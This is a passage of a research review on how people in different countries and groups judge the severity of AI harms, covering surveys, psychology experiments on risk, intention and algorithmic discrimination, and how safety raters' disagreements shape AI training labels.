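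In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) compared views of AI in Germany and China. They used the same 71 scenarios as in their 2025 comparison of German experts and the public, but recruited 52 people from Germany and 60 from China through personal contacts. On a scale from −100 to +100, the Chinese participants rated the scenarios' value at +20 on average, and the German participants rated it at −12. The German participants also saw more risk (18 against 4).

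Across all 71 scenarios, the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.63 for value and 0.42 for likelihood. Like the German experts and public, the two groups agreed more about whether a development would be good than about whether it would happen. Because the list mixes harms with benefits, the next table covers only the 12 outright harms from the 2025 comparison and adds the German public's ratings from that study. The ranks, in brackets, run from worst to least bad, and an equals sign marks a tie.

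| In 10 years, AI... | Chinese sample (60 people) | German sample (52 people) | German public (1,100 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | −50 (1) | −47 (7) | −66 (1) |
| supervises our private life | −25 (2) | −64 (3) | −51 (2) |
| threatens my private future | −7 (3) | −60 (4=) | −26 (12) |
| destroys humanity | −5 (4=) | −38 (9) | −43 (5) |
| divides society | −5 (4=) | −60 (4=) | −40 (7) |
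| escapes human control | −4 (6) | −67 (2) | −46 (3) |
| considers humans a threat | 2 (7) | −70 (1) | −43 (6) |
| destroys many jobs | 6 (8) | −39 (8) | −34 (9) |
| threatens my professional future | 10 (9) | −33 (10=) | −28 (11) |
| leads to personal loneliness | 17 (10) | −33 (10=) | −44 (4) |
| makes society lazy | 19 (11) | −33 (10=) | −36 (8) |
| prefers certain groups of people | 21 (12) | −56 (6) | −33 (10) |

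The Chinese sample's ranking of AI harms has a rank correlation of 0.46 with the small German sample's and 0.47 with the German public's. The two German rankings match each other less well, at 0.24, so these figures are no evidence that Germans and Chinese people order AI harms differently. All three correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 12 harms.

The small samples are the likely reason. Each participant rated 15 scenarios, so only about 11 Germans and 12 or 13 Chinese participants rated each one. If one of 11 people switched from one end of the scale to the other, the average would move by 18 points. Some results are also hard to believe. On the question about personal risk, the Germans rated AI that increases social justice as very risky (+83) and AI that destroys humanity as fairly safe (−21).

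Brauner and colleagues advise caution about individual scenarios and rely on averages over many of them. The overall difference in attitude between the two samples is much better supported, but it may not hold for the two populations because most participants were young and highly educated.

### Surveys that ask about particular AI harms

KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) has the widest coverage. The University of Melbourne led the study, which surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). Respondents rated their concern about 13 possible negative outcomes of AI.

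People in almost every country were most concerned about cybersecurity or the loss of human contact, including in India and all six Latin American countries in the study (Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico). Job loss came first or tied for first in China, Egypt, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. In every country, people were least concerned about bias or environmental damage. As with online content, countries agreed on the top and bottom of the list, although its 13 outcomes did not include physical injury or mass catastrophe.

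This agreement is less impressive than it sounds because most of the figures are close together. Across all countries, 85 percent of people were concerned about cybersecurity, 80 percent about job loss, and 80 to 85 percent about each of five other harms. Bias had the lowest figure, at 68 percent. The percentages also count everyone who was at least moderately concerned, so two countries could have the same percentages even if many more people in one of them were extremely worried about a particular harm.

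KPMG suggests that bias may rank low because people do not know that AI can reproduce biases in its data. Bias was also the outcome that the fewest people had seen or experienced (31 percent). But experience does not explain the whole order, since inaccurate results were the second most commonly experienced problem (54 percent) and ranked only tenth as a concern. People may find such errors easy to correct.

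A newer poll seems to contradict the KPMG study's finding that it was mainly people in poorer countries who ranked job loss first. In *AI becomes a top global concern*, Zhang and Johnson describe a 2026 survey by the British research firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. Job displacement, loss of human control and misuse were among the most common fears, and worries about white-collar and entry-level jobs were especially acute in rich countries.

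The two findings are compatible because one is about how common a worry is and the other is about how worries rank within a country. Suppose 60 percent of people in a poorer country worry about job loss and 55 percent about cybersecurity, while in a richer country the figures are 75 and 80 percent. Worry about job loss is more common in the richer country, but it ranks first only in the poorer one. Opinion may also have changed in the year or more between the surveys.

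Two other surveys covered only jobs. In S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026), about half of adult internet users in China and the United States agreed that AI might replace their jobs, compared with two-thirds in India and South Korea. Each pair includes a richer and a poorer country, so income alone does not explain the pattern. The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions* reports that only 13 percent of respondents in Pakistan were worried about AI replacing their work.

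India and Pakistan may be closer than they look from these numbers. S&P Global asked internet users whether AI might replace their jobs, which is a question about likelihood, while the Pakistani figure measures worry. Neither figure measures how bad people think losing a job would be.

### Optimism is a different question

Much of the international data measures only whether people feel positive or negative about AI. In the Public First survey, Nigeria had the highest net share of people who expected AI to make society better, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. The United States and Canada were the most negative. Such results do not show which harms people think are worst and are a poor guide even to how concerned people are.

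In the KPMG study, 74 percent of Nigerians but only 30 percent of Australians thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks. Yet concern about the listed harms was almost the same in emerging economies (78 percent) and advanced ones (79 percent). More people expected benefits in emerging economies (90 percent) than in advanced ones (79 percent). People in poorer countries may worry about the same things as people in richer ones but expect more benefit from AI.

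A country's general mood about AI can be a misleading guide to how seriously its people take the dangers. India was among the most optimistic countries in the Public First survey. But in GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026), which compares members of Generation Z in 33 countries, India and the United States tied for the largest share who considered AI's dangers "very serious" (40 percent). Indonesia and South Africa followed at 39 percent each, while Kenya had 34 percent, Nigeria 28 percent and Brazil 23 percent. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), concern about AI also rose faster in India between 2024 and 2025 than in any other country surveyed.

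Young people in poorer countries may think about AI's benefits first. A 2026 survey, reported by the South African technology site Stuff, covered 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 in ten countries in Africa and South Asia. Many emphasized opportunities more than the job losses, misinformation and mental health risks that people in richer countries often discuss, and nearly 80 percent expected AI to improve education. Someone who sees AI mainly as a way to learn could still think losing a job to it would be terrible.

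The surveys with the best samples often have the broadest questions. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) draws on nationally representative surveys in 25 countries. Interviews were face to face in ten of them, including Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa, so they could reach people who are not online. But the questions covered general concern and excitement, and trust in regulators. The KPMG study covered particular harms, but used online panels.

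### What can look like a cultural difference

Jiang and colleagues offer no cultural explanations for their results, because they have no evidence of why people answered as they did and do not want to encourage stereotypes. Cross-cultural theories of morality offer possible reasons, but several simpler causes can produce the same differences between countries.

Some differences between countries may come from translation. Schoenebeck and colleagues found in testing that "physical harm" confused people once translated, so they asked about personal safety instead. Even a perfectly translated harm may be unfamiliar in some countries. Jiang and colleagues took their 66 kinds of content from the rules of social media platforms, and acknowledge that these reflect an American view of what can go wrong. The list may omit some harms that matter elsewhere, and participants may have had to guess what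 some items meant. The gap of 45 places on posts that sexualize minors could partly reflect how people in each country understood the phrase.

People in different countries may also use rating scales differently. Researchers can test for some of these differences, as Palladino, Menesini and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived Severity of Cyberbullying*, did with 1,964 pupils in Estonia, Germany, Italy and Turkey. Each pupil rated how severe 32 invented incidents were. The incidents varied in whether, for example, the bully was anonymous or the victim was unable to fight back. The team then checked how far a single statistical model could describe all four countries, adding one requirement at a time:

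1. The same incidents group together in each country.
2. The link between pupils' underlying views and their rating of each incident is equally strong.
3. Pupils with the same underlying view give an incident the same rating on average.
4. Pupils' views vary by the same amount.
5. Pupils' average views are the same.

The results met every requirement except the last, which suggests that the questions worked similarly in all four countries and that the averages differed. Turkish pupils rated every incident as more severe than the others did, but a national habit of choosing higher numbers for everything could produce the same result. Such a habit could not explain why German pupils found anonymous attacks more threatening while Italian pupils found them less so. Response habits are therefore a bigger problem when comparing how severely countries rate incidents than when comparing how they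 rank them.

Samples also differ in ways that have little to do with culture. In the KPMG study, 87 percent of Indian respondents and 78 percent of Nigerian respondents had a university degree, far higher shares than in either country's population. The researchers found the same differences between countries after adjusting for age and education, but no adjustment can account for the views of people who never go online. In the harassment study, the median age was 21 in Mongolia and 44 in the United States, and 69 percent of the Caribbean participants were women. Women rated every combination of harassment and harm higher than men did, so the Caribbean average would probably have been lower with equal numbers of men and women.

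The same event can also do more damage in one place than in another. Schoenebeck and colleagues cite research in South Asia in which an activist described honor killings that followed when a woman appeared in a photo with a boy. A participant there who rates a leaked photo as extremely harmful may share an American's values but correctly expect worse consequences. People in emerging economies were also more likely to have seen or experienced job loss due to AI (46 percent, compared with 34 percent in advanced economies), which may help explain why job loss ranked first in some emerging economies.

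Concern can also change much faster than culture. In Brazil, the share of people who were worried about AI rose from 49 percent in 2022 to 75 percent in 2024, according to KPMG. Familiarity with AI varies too. IT-Online reports that 53 percent of adults in Japan but only 12 percent in Kenya told Pew they had heard or read a lot about AI. A Kenyan who has barely heard of AI may give a low rating to a harm that would alarm her if she knew more about AI.

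Brauner and colleagues suggest that trust in government, which earlier studies have linked to more positive views of AI, may explain part of the contrast between Germany and China. For a scenario that participants rated as neutral in both risk and benefit, the fitted model predicts a value of about +10 in China and −10 in Germany, so something other than perceived risk and benefit must have affected the ratings. The study did not measure trust in government, though, and the two samples had almost identical levels of trust in other people.

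Trust in government varies widely between countries. In Pew's survey, 89 percent of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with a median of 55 percent across the 25 countries. Someone who trusts the authorities may rate AI surveillance as mild because she expects them to use it only against criminals, while someone who distrusts them imagines the police reading her messages. The two may still agree on how bad abusive surveillance would be. People who fear their government may also hesitate to criticize surveillance in a survey, which would make them look as trusting as people who approve of it. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking participants in each country to rate the same case, specifying who runs the system, what it records and what happens to the people it monitors.

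## What experiments show about why a harm seems severe

Surveys show that people rank harms differently, but seldom why. Experiments can help explain this by changing one feature of a case, such as whether anyone meant to do harm, and keeping the rest the same. The same damage often seems worse when someone intended it, and the same discrimination provokes less anger when an algorithm is responsible. Few of these experiments measured severity itself. Most measured outrage, blame or how wrong an act seemed, and people can differ on all of these while agreeing on how much damage occurred.

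### Dread, unfamiliarity and expected deaths

In the 1970s, psychologists in Oregon began to study why the public feared some technologies much more than experts did. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked four groups to judge the risk of dying from 30 activities and technologies. Participants gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant an item was 20 times as risky. The groups disagreed sharply about nuclear power.

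| Group | People | Rank of nuclear power (1 = riskiest) |
|---|---|---|
| League of Women Voters members | 40 | 1 |
| College students | 30 | 1 |
| Members of a business and professional club | 25 | 8 |
| Risk experts | 15 | 20 |

The experts' risk ratings followed estimated annual deaths so closely that Slovic and colleagues thought the experts treated risk and annual deaths as the same thing. Laypeople's ratings followed annual deaths only moderately. They did not think nuclear power killed many people in a normal year, but they feared what could happen in a bad one. Almost 40 percent expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. A government safety study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting later deaths from cancer.

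Participants also rated each item on nine characteristics, such as whether people face the risk voluntarily, understand it and dread it. All four groups gave similar ratings, and nuclear power came out at or near the bad end on every undesirable characteristic. For the League members and students, dread, the chance that a mishap would be fatal, and their own estimates of deaths predicted the risk ratings almost perfectly. The experts saw the same features in nuclear power, but their risk ratings were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics.

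The team found that two underlying factors, usually called "dread" and "unknown", could represent the nine characteristics. The "unknown" factor covers risks that are new, delayed or poorly understood. In this study, laypeople's ratings were more closely related to dread and lethality than to unfamiliarity, which is often mentioned alongside dread as a cause of public fear.

The contrast with experts rests on only 15 people, who could not have been specialists in all 30 items. In 2001, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine comparisons of experts and the public and found little good evidence that experts judge risks differently or more accurately. Lennart Sjöberg objected that the near-perfect predictions were for group averages, which remove most of the differences between people. He found that the same characteristics predicted individual judgments much less well. Dread may also be partly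 a result of seeing something as risky, rather than a cause of it.

*Are You Biased Against Nuclear Power?* (Johnson, 2019) describes an experiment that tested whether a technology's name affects how people judge it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and the University of California, San Diego, gave participants accurate information about the risks and benefits of different power sources. Participants were more favorable to nuclear power when its name was hidden, so their reluctance came partly from the label and not only from the number of deaths.

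Other researchers have found a similarly negative view of nuclear power in many countries. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, revisited the research that Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues published in 1978. Sokolowska and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, repeated it with 24 items that reflected contemporary concerns. Each participant rated the risks and benefits of every item, which made it easier to analyze individuals as well as averages.

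None of these studies tested AI harms, and the pattern may not carry over. In the German survey by Brauner and colleagues, experts rated the destruction of humanity as worse than the public did, the opposite of what we would expect if dread worked as it did for nuclear power. AI experts also cannot use annual deaths to judge a catastrophe that has never happened. The Delphi panel had to imagine how one might occur, much as the League members did when they estimated deaths in a disastrous year.

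### Intention

People may see the damage itself as greater when someone caused it on purpose. Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske tested this in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013). In one experiment, participants saw a list of the costs of a water shortage and estimated the total. Those who believed a man had caused the shortage on purpose overestimated the total, while those who believed he had caused it by accident came close to the right figure. These estimates are more direct evidence of how severe the harm seemed than ratings of blame would be, because both groups saw the same costs and only had to add them up.

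An American survey shows a similar pattern. In 1977, Marvin Wolfgang and colleagues had about 60,000 people rate how serious various crimes were compared with stealing a bicycle. Respondents could choose any number, and the team combined the ratings into one score for each crime.

| Crime | Seriousness |
|---|---|
| Bombing a public building and killing 20 people | 72.1 |
| Stabbing someone to death | 35.7 |
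| Intentionally injuring someone, who then dies | 35.6 |
| Killing someone by driving recklessly | 19.5 |
| Refusing to sell someone a house because of race | 5.4 |

One person dies in each case, but the intentional injury scored almost twice as high as the reckless driving. These are crimes, so respondents may have been thinking about punishment as well as harm.

The effect of intention could help explain why criminal misuse of AI often ranks near the top of lists of AI harms. Both experts and the public in the German survey rated it worse than the end of humanity. But the survey did not vary intention separately, and people may also have found criminal misuse easier to imagine.

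### Victims, numbers and bodily harm

A single named victim can attract more sympathy than a large group. In the best-known experiment, by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), people who had just earned $5 could give some of it to a charity. They gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the study with 1,004 participants and found no such effect. An earlier review by Lee and Feeley found an average correlation of only 0.05 between whether a victim was identifiable and people's willingness to help.

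The effect, if it exists, is therefore probably small, and these studies measured generosity rather than severity. If it also applies to severity, it would make some AI harms seem less severe than others. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car has a name and a face, but an applicant rejected by a biased hiring system may never find out why, and reporters may have only a percentage to print.

There is stronger evidence that severity ratings rise more slowly than the number of victims. In the crime survey, the bombing killed 20 times as many people as the stabbing but scored only twice as high. If scores doubled with every twentyfold increase in deaths, a crime that killed a million people would seem only about 25 times as serious as one that killed a single person. This is just an illustration, because nobody asked about such a crime and the bombing and stabbing also differ in method. In 2011,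 Loran Nordgren and Mary-Hunter McDonnell found that people even judged a crime less severe if it had more victims. They suggested this happens because a small group is easier to picture.

If this holds for AI harms, people who agree on the number of deaths could still disagree about how much worse a mass catastrophe is than a single fatal accident. Someone who multiplies by the number of victims would judge the catastrophe far worse, while someone who goes by how each case feels might see a much smaller gap. Both would still rank the catastrophe first, so a simple ranking would not show their disagreement.

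People often regard bodily harm as worse than harm they cannot see. In the crime survey, racial discrimination in housing scored less than a sixth as high as a fatal stabbing, though attitudes to discrimination have changed since 1977. By contrast, in Jiang and colleagues' survey of online content in eight countries, the typical item involving financial harm or loss of privacy ranked as more severe than the typical item involving violence. But a post that shows violence does not injure the viewer, while a post with someone's bank details can lead directly to a loss. Neither survey asked about AI, so they give only a rough idea of how people would rank an injury by a robot against a data leak.

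### Anger at biased algorithms

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of intention more directly in a case involving AI. They told participants about an invented technology company that hired almost no women. In one version, a human resources specialist had rated women's applications lower than men's. In the other, a self-learning algorithm had. The rest of the story was the same.

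In the main experiment, with 770 Americans, participants rated how angry, outraged and disgusted they were on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 73.4 for the human and 61.1 for the algorithm. Psychologists often express such a gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary:

d = (73.4 − 61.1) / 29.2 = 0.42.

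If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had read about the human would be angrier about 62 percent of the time. This gap is modest, and most people were still angry at the algorithm's decisions.

Bigman and colleagues repeated the comparison with other samples and other kinds of discrimination.

| Sample | People | Discrimination by | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment (US) | 770 | Gender | 0.42 |
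| Replication A | 122 | Race | 0.80 |
| Replication B | 241 | Age | 0.34 |
| Replication C | 241 | Gender | 0.46 |
| Replication D (UK) | 1,503 | Gender | 0.26 |
| Replication E | 240 | Race | 0.39 |
| Norwegian technology workers | 155 | Gender | 0.34 |

The smallest sample produced the largest effect, as often happens when estimates are noisy. The British sample was the largest and most closely resembled a national population, so its figure of 0.26 is probably the best estimate for the general public. In the main experiment, the team first recruited 240 people and found no significant difference, then registered a plan to recruit about 800. Adding participants after an unclear result raises the risk of a false positive, but the final difference was much too large for this to be a likely explanation.

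The team attributed the gap in outrage to motive. Participants thought the algorithm was less prejudiced than the specialist (59 against 75), and the gap disappeared once the team accounted for this. That does not prove that perceived prejudice caused the anger, because people who were less angry for some other reason may also have been less inclined to see prejudice.

Chinese researchers provide stronger evidence that it matters whether a system seems to have a mind. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less desire for moral punishment than human discrimination* (Xu, Yu and Peng, 2022) reports six experiments on how much people wanted to punish discrimination. In the first, people wanted to punish a human more than an algorithm, but the difference narrowly missed significance (d = 0.27). In the second, the difference was larger (d = 0.38). Another experiment varied whether the algorithm appeared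 to have free will. Desire to punish averaged 4.98 for a human, 4.56 for an algorithm with free will and 3.94 for one without. Making the algorithm seem more human also increased the desire to punish it. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* (2024) describes experiments in which the South Korean researcher Minjoo Joo found that people blamed AI more when it seemed to have a humanlike mind.

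Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Moral Deficiency Effect of Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making*, found a larger effect among 176 participants in China. Each participant read about discrimination by education, age and gender, with either an AI or a manager making all the decisions. Responses were about 0.9 points weaker for the AI (d of about 0.8) on a seven-point scale that combined judgments, emotions and willingness to act. The participants' average age was 24, so the result may not hold for the whole population.

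In this experiment, people were less concerned about discrimination by an AI than by a human. The gap was about the same for all three kinds of discrimination, so using an AI did not clearly change how they ranked. The kind of discrimination mattered less than who was responsible, since the mildest of the three scored only about 0.3 points below the others. It is unclear which kind was mildest, because the averages published in *Moral deficiency in AI decision-making* (2026) conflict. The overall scores indicate education, but the scores for judgments, emotions and actions, which make up the overall scores, indicate gender.

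Anger at an algorithm's decision also differs from anger at the company that uses it. In another experiment by Bigman and colleagues, participants rated their outrage at a company before and after learning that it had discriminated. Beforehand, they were more outraged at a company that used an algorithm than at one that did not (24 against 11). Afterward, the ratings were 65 and 60, a difference that could be due to chance. Learning about the discrimination therefore increased outrage less when an algorithm was responsible, but the company using the algorithm did not end up facing less outrage than the other. In a further experiment, people judged a discriminating company slightly less harshly if it had used an algorithm (54 against 60), and across the full set of studies they were also less likely to hold such a company legally liable.

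The initial anger fits the argument in *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) that people can feel dehumanized when a machine with no understanding of fairness makes important decisions about them. An employer could therefore anger people just by using an algorithm, then face a smaller increase in anger when it turns out to be biased.

Some surveys of the public rank bias low among AI harms, perhaps partly because respondents imagine bias without a prejudiced motive. But the lack of motive cannot explain why experts in the Pew survey ranked bias higher than the public did. Among the Norwegian technology workers, those who said they knew more about AI had a larger gap between their outrage at human bias and at algorithmic bias, which suggests that experts would rank bias lower than the public does.

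### Physical injury, privacy and job loss

Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, described dozens of scenarios to 5,904 people in the United States. Each participant read about either a human or a machine doing the same thing. Participants tended to judge the machine more harshly than the human in scenarios with physical harm, such as car accidents, but less harshly in scenarios about unfairness, such as biased hiring.

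Participants also rated how harmful each action was, which is close to rating its severity. They rated car accidents as more harmful when a machine was driving, and cases of bias as slightly more harmful when a human was responsible, even though the outcomes were the same. Replacing a human with a machine can therefore change how people rank harms, as well as how severe they consider each one. For example, someone could consider prejudice worse than careless driving in humans but rank the two in the opposite order for machines.

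Hidalgo and colleagues summarized more than 27,000 responses with the equation

wrongness = constant + a × harm + b × intention + c × harm × intention

where harm and intention run from 0 to 1, and wrongness runs from 0 ("extremely right") to 1 ("extremely wrong"). They estimated it separately for humans and machines.

| | a (harm) | b (intention) | c (harm × intention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.182 | −0.163 | 0.513 |
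| Machine | 0.345 | −0.168 | 0.303 |

When an action is unintentional, going from no harm to extreme harm adds 0.18 to its judged wrongness if a human did it and 0.35 if a machine did. When the action is fully intentional, the same change adds 0.70 for a human and 0.65 for a machine. People thus seem to forgive a person's accident more readily than a machine's. In the researchers' summary, people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes, though the researchers call this a simplification. They also call one of the model's assumptions "heroic", because participants' ratings of harm and intention depended on whether the actor was a human or a machine.

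Not all research supports this division between injury and unfairness. *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence* (Wilson, Stefanik and Shank, 2022) found in two studies that people judged humans more wrong and more blameworthy than AIs across a range of scenarios. *How AI Reshapes Human Morality*, a 2025 review, concludes that people blame AI more than humans when it causes harm. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found no difference, because blame depended on whether the human or machine had broken a norm. These researchers used different scenarios and sometimes different questions. People may think that a machine that injures someone has failed at its job, but that one that discriminates has only copied people's habits.

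Blame can also spread from one AI system to others. In an experiment in *The AI Double Standard* (2024), one AI's bad behavior lowered people's opinion of AIs in general more than one person's bad behavior lowered their opinion of people in general. One widely reported accident could therefore raise concern about many unrelated AI systems.

People's reactions to job loss depend on its cause, even when the number of jobs lost is the same. Hidalgo and colleagues described employers who cut costs by replacing local staff with either technology or foreign workers. Participants generally objected less to the technology, most clearly for truck drivers, but for teachers they disliked both options about equally. People may see competition with machines as inevitable, or think it exploitative for employers to profit from foreign workers' lower wages. The result shows only that participants reacted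 more strongly to some other causes of job loss, and they may still consider job loss from AI serious.

The privacy scenarios had less consistent results, which a general fear of machines cannot explain. Participants preferred human observers to machines for monitoring school attendance and public transport, but preferred machines at an airport terminal and had no clear preference in shopping malls. They disliked every version of a citizen-scoring scheme, but they disliked it more when it relied on a hotline for reporting neighbors than when it used AI and big data.

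### One moral concern or several

Psychologists disagree about what makes an act seem wrong. Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein argue that all moral judgment depends on perceived harm. In their theory of dyadic morality, people compare an act with a template in which someone with intentions (the agent) harms someone who can suffer (the patient). The more closely the act fits the template, the more immoral it seems. Two people can therefore disagree about an act because only one of them sees a victim.

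Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham, Mohammad Atari and others argue that people have several separate moral concerns, so an act can seem wrong because it is disloyal or degrading even if it hurts nobody. Their moral foundations theory includes care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity (also called purity) and sometimes liberty, according to *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations* (Maninger and Shank, 2022).

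Haidt's side cites wrongs that appear harmless. In 1993 Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias interviewed 360 people in Brazil and the United States about acts such as a family eating its dog after a car killed it. Many participants, especially poorer ones, called such acts wrong while saying that nobody had been hurt. In 2023 Atari and colleagues published a new questionnaire based on data from 25 populations and found that fairness divided into two concerns, equality (treating people alike) and proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute).

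Gray's side replies that the people condemning these acts do see victims. In experiments that Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward published in 2014, participants were more likely to see victims in supposedly harmless wrongs when they had to answer quickly, which suggests that they didn't invent the victims later to justify their disapproval. Gray's side also cites interviews in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar, where people objected to a widow eating fish. They thought that she would hurt her dead husband's spirit, though an outsider might see the objection as a rule about purity.

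The cross-cultural evidence does not settle the dispute. Atari's questionnaire shows that people distinguish several concerns, but they could still judge how bad a violation is by the harm they perceive. The interviews in India show that beliefs about harm differ between cultures, but not that these beliefs caused the disapproval. In a doctoral thesis, Myers (2022) found that people tend to respond to harm by trying to change the wrongdoer's behavior and to impurity by avoiding the wrongdoer. This fits better with the view that harm and impurity are separate concerns, although people might also avoid someone because they expect harm.

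Maninger and Shank tested these concerns with artificial agents. They adapted 18 short scenarios, three for each of the six foundations, so that the wrongdoer was either a person or a machine. In one, a robot mascot boos its own school's team, and in another, a weight-loss kiosk tells a woman she looks fat in her jeans. People blamed the machines less across all the foundations, and more often thought a machine had done nothing wrong. They were also less likely to see a machine's behavior as oppressing someone or defying authority. Both violations depend on social relationships, which people may find hard to imagine a machine having.

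The two theories lead to different expectations about AI harms. The table is an interpretation of the theories, not a set of results.

| Harm | If only perceived harm matters | If people have several moral concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy loss | A leak seems severe when people can picture a victim, such as a woman whose stalker finds her address | Secret monitoring can seem severe even if nobody suffers, especially to people who value liberty |
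| Manipulation | A fake video seems worse the more damage people think it did | An attempt to sway an election can seem severe even if it fails, especially as a betrayal of one's country |
| Discrimination | A biased system seems worse when the people it rejects lose a lot and somebody intended it | Bias can seem severe even if the losses are small, but people who value equality and people who value proportionality may disagree about what counts as bias |

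The theories also suggest different ways to reduce disagreement. If only perceived harm matters, people who come to agree about who gets hurt and how badly should rank the harms more similarly. If several separate concerns matter, people could agree on all of that and still rank the harms differently. Countries could then differ in the same way. A country where many people value authority might be less troubled by police surveillance, even if its people knew exactly what the police did with the data.

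Existing experiments with AI give each side some support. Hidalgo and colleagues found that ratings of harm alone explained more than 40 percent of the variation in how wrong actions seemed, while ratings of intention alone explained 2 percent or less. Harm is therefore important, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained. In cases of unfairness, the difference in how people judged humans and machines came mostly from the intention they attributed to each, as Gray's theory would predict. Intention did not account for most of the difference in cases of physical harm, although Gray's template should fit those cases best.

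## How people who label AI outputs judge harm

Companies that build AI systems pay people, called safety raters, to judge how harmful the systems' outputs are. Developers use these judgments to train and test the systems, which affects what the systems refuse to write or draw. In the most detailed recent study, of images, women and Black raters gave higher harm scores than men and white raters, but people within each group also disagreed widely. Raters judge a narrower range of harms than survey respondents do, because no single output amounts to mass job loss or a catastrophe.

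### From a score to a label

The process usually has five steps:

1. The developer writes a safety policy, which defines harmful content, and collects outputs to check.
2. Several raters, often three to five, judge each output. Some choose "safe" or "unsafe", and others give a score, such as 0 to 4.
3. If the raters gave scores, the developer picks a cutoff above which an output counts as unsafe.
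4. The developer combines the answers into one label, usually by majority vote.
5. The labels serve as training examples, as rewards that steer the system during training, and as answer keys for tests.

The developer's sense of what is worse affects the label through the policy, which tells raters what to look for, and through the cutoff, the lowest score that counts as a vote for "unsafe". *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) lists the scores that 35 people gave an AI-generated image requested as "stubbed toe nothing gory". One person gave it 0, four gave it 1, fourteen 2, ten 3 and six 4. With a cutoff of 2, 30 of the 35 vote "unsafe", but with a cutoff of 3 only 16 do, so the label changes to "safe". At the higher cutoff, the women alone would have labeled the image unsafe (11 of 18 voted "unsafe") and the men alone would have labeled it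 safe (5 of 17 did).

A majority vote can also erase a view that some raters hold consistently. In this invented example, five raters judge six images, and U means unsafe.

| Image | Ana | Ben | Cem | Dina | Eli | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabbing | U | U | U | U | U | Unsafe |
| Car crash | U | U | safe | U | U | Unsafe |
| Stereotype of a nationality | safe | safe | safe | U | U | Safe |
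| Stereotype of a religion | safe | safe | safe | U | U | Safe |
| Stereotype of an accent | safe | safe | safe | U | U | Safe |
| Mountain lake | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | Safe |

Dina and Eli flagged every stereotype, but a system trained on the last column would learn to treat stereotypes as no more harmful than a lake. The labels would be the same if two different raters had carelessly voted "unsafe" each time. Hiring more raters makes the minority's view even less likely to decide the label. If 40 percent of all raters would flag an image, a random panel of five labels it unsafe about 32 percent of the time, but a panel of 101 does so only about 2 percent of the time.

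### The DIVE dataset

To find out whether such minorities exist, researchers need many ratings of the same outputs from people whose backgrounds they know. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, collected such ratings in a dataset called DIVE, which covers 1,000 AI-generated images, each paired with the prompt that produced it. The 637 raters came from the United States and the United Kingdom and were spread almost evenly over 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. Each person rated about 50 images, and people from 20 to 30 of these groups rated each image.

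The images in DIVE came from a public contest to make image generators produce harmful pictures from innocent-looking prompts. The team sorted them into bias (450), sexually explicit content (300) and violence (250), and favored images that earlier raters had disagreed about. Disagreement in DIVE is therefore probably higher than for ordinary outputs.

Raters answered two questions on a scale from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). The table shows the averages.

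| Raters | How harmful do you find this? | How harmful would others find this? | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 | 0.25 |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 | 0.39 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 | 0.15 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 | 0.32 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 | 0.33 |
| Latino | 0.90 | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 | 0.38 |

The three age groups had almost identical averages on both questions. The ethnic categories are broad, since "South Asian" includes Southeast Asian people and "East Asian" includes people from the Middle East.

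Every group expected other people to find the images more harmful than it did. The groups also differed less when predicting other people's views, with the gap between women and men shrinking from 0.23 to 0.09. Rastogi and colleagues call the two answers "harm to self" and "harm to others", but for the second, raters predicted other people's opinions rather than judging how much damage an image would do. People who disagree about an image may still make similar guesses about how the public would react.

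Women may have given higher scores because many of the images sexualized women. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea with the same data in *Just a strange pic*. They removed the 350 images that were sexual or about gender, then again compared men and women on the gap between their two answers. The result barely changed, so women's reactions to pictures of women do not seem to explain it. Removing the 200 images about race or nationality made just as little difference to the comparison between white and other raters.

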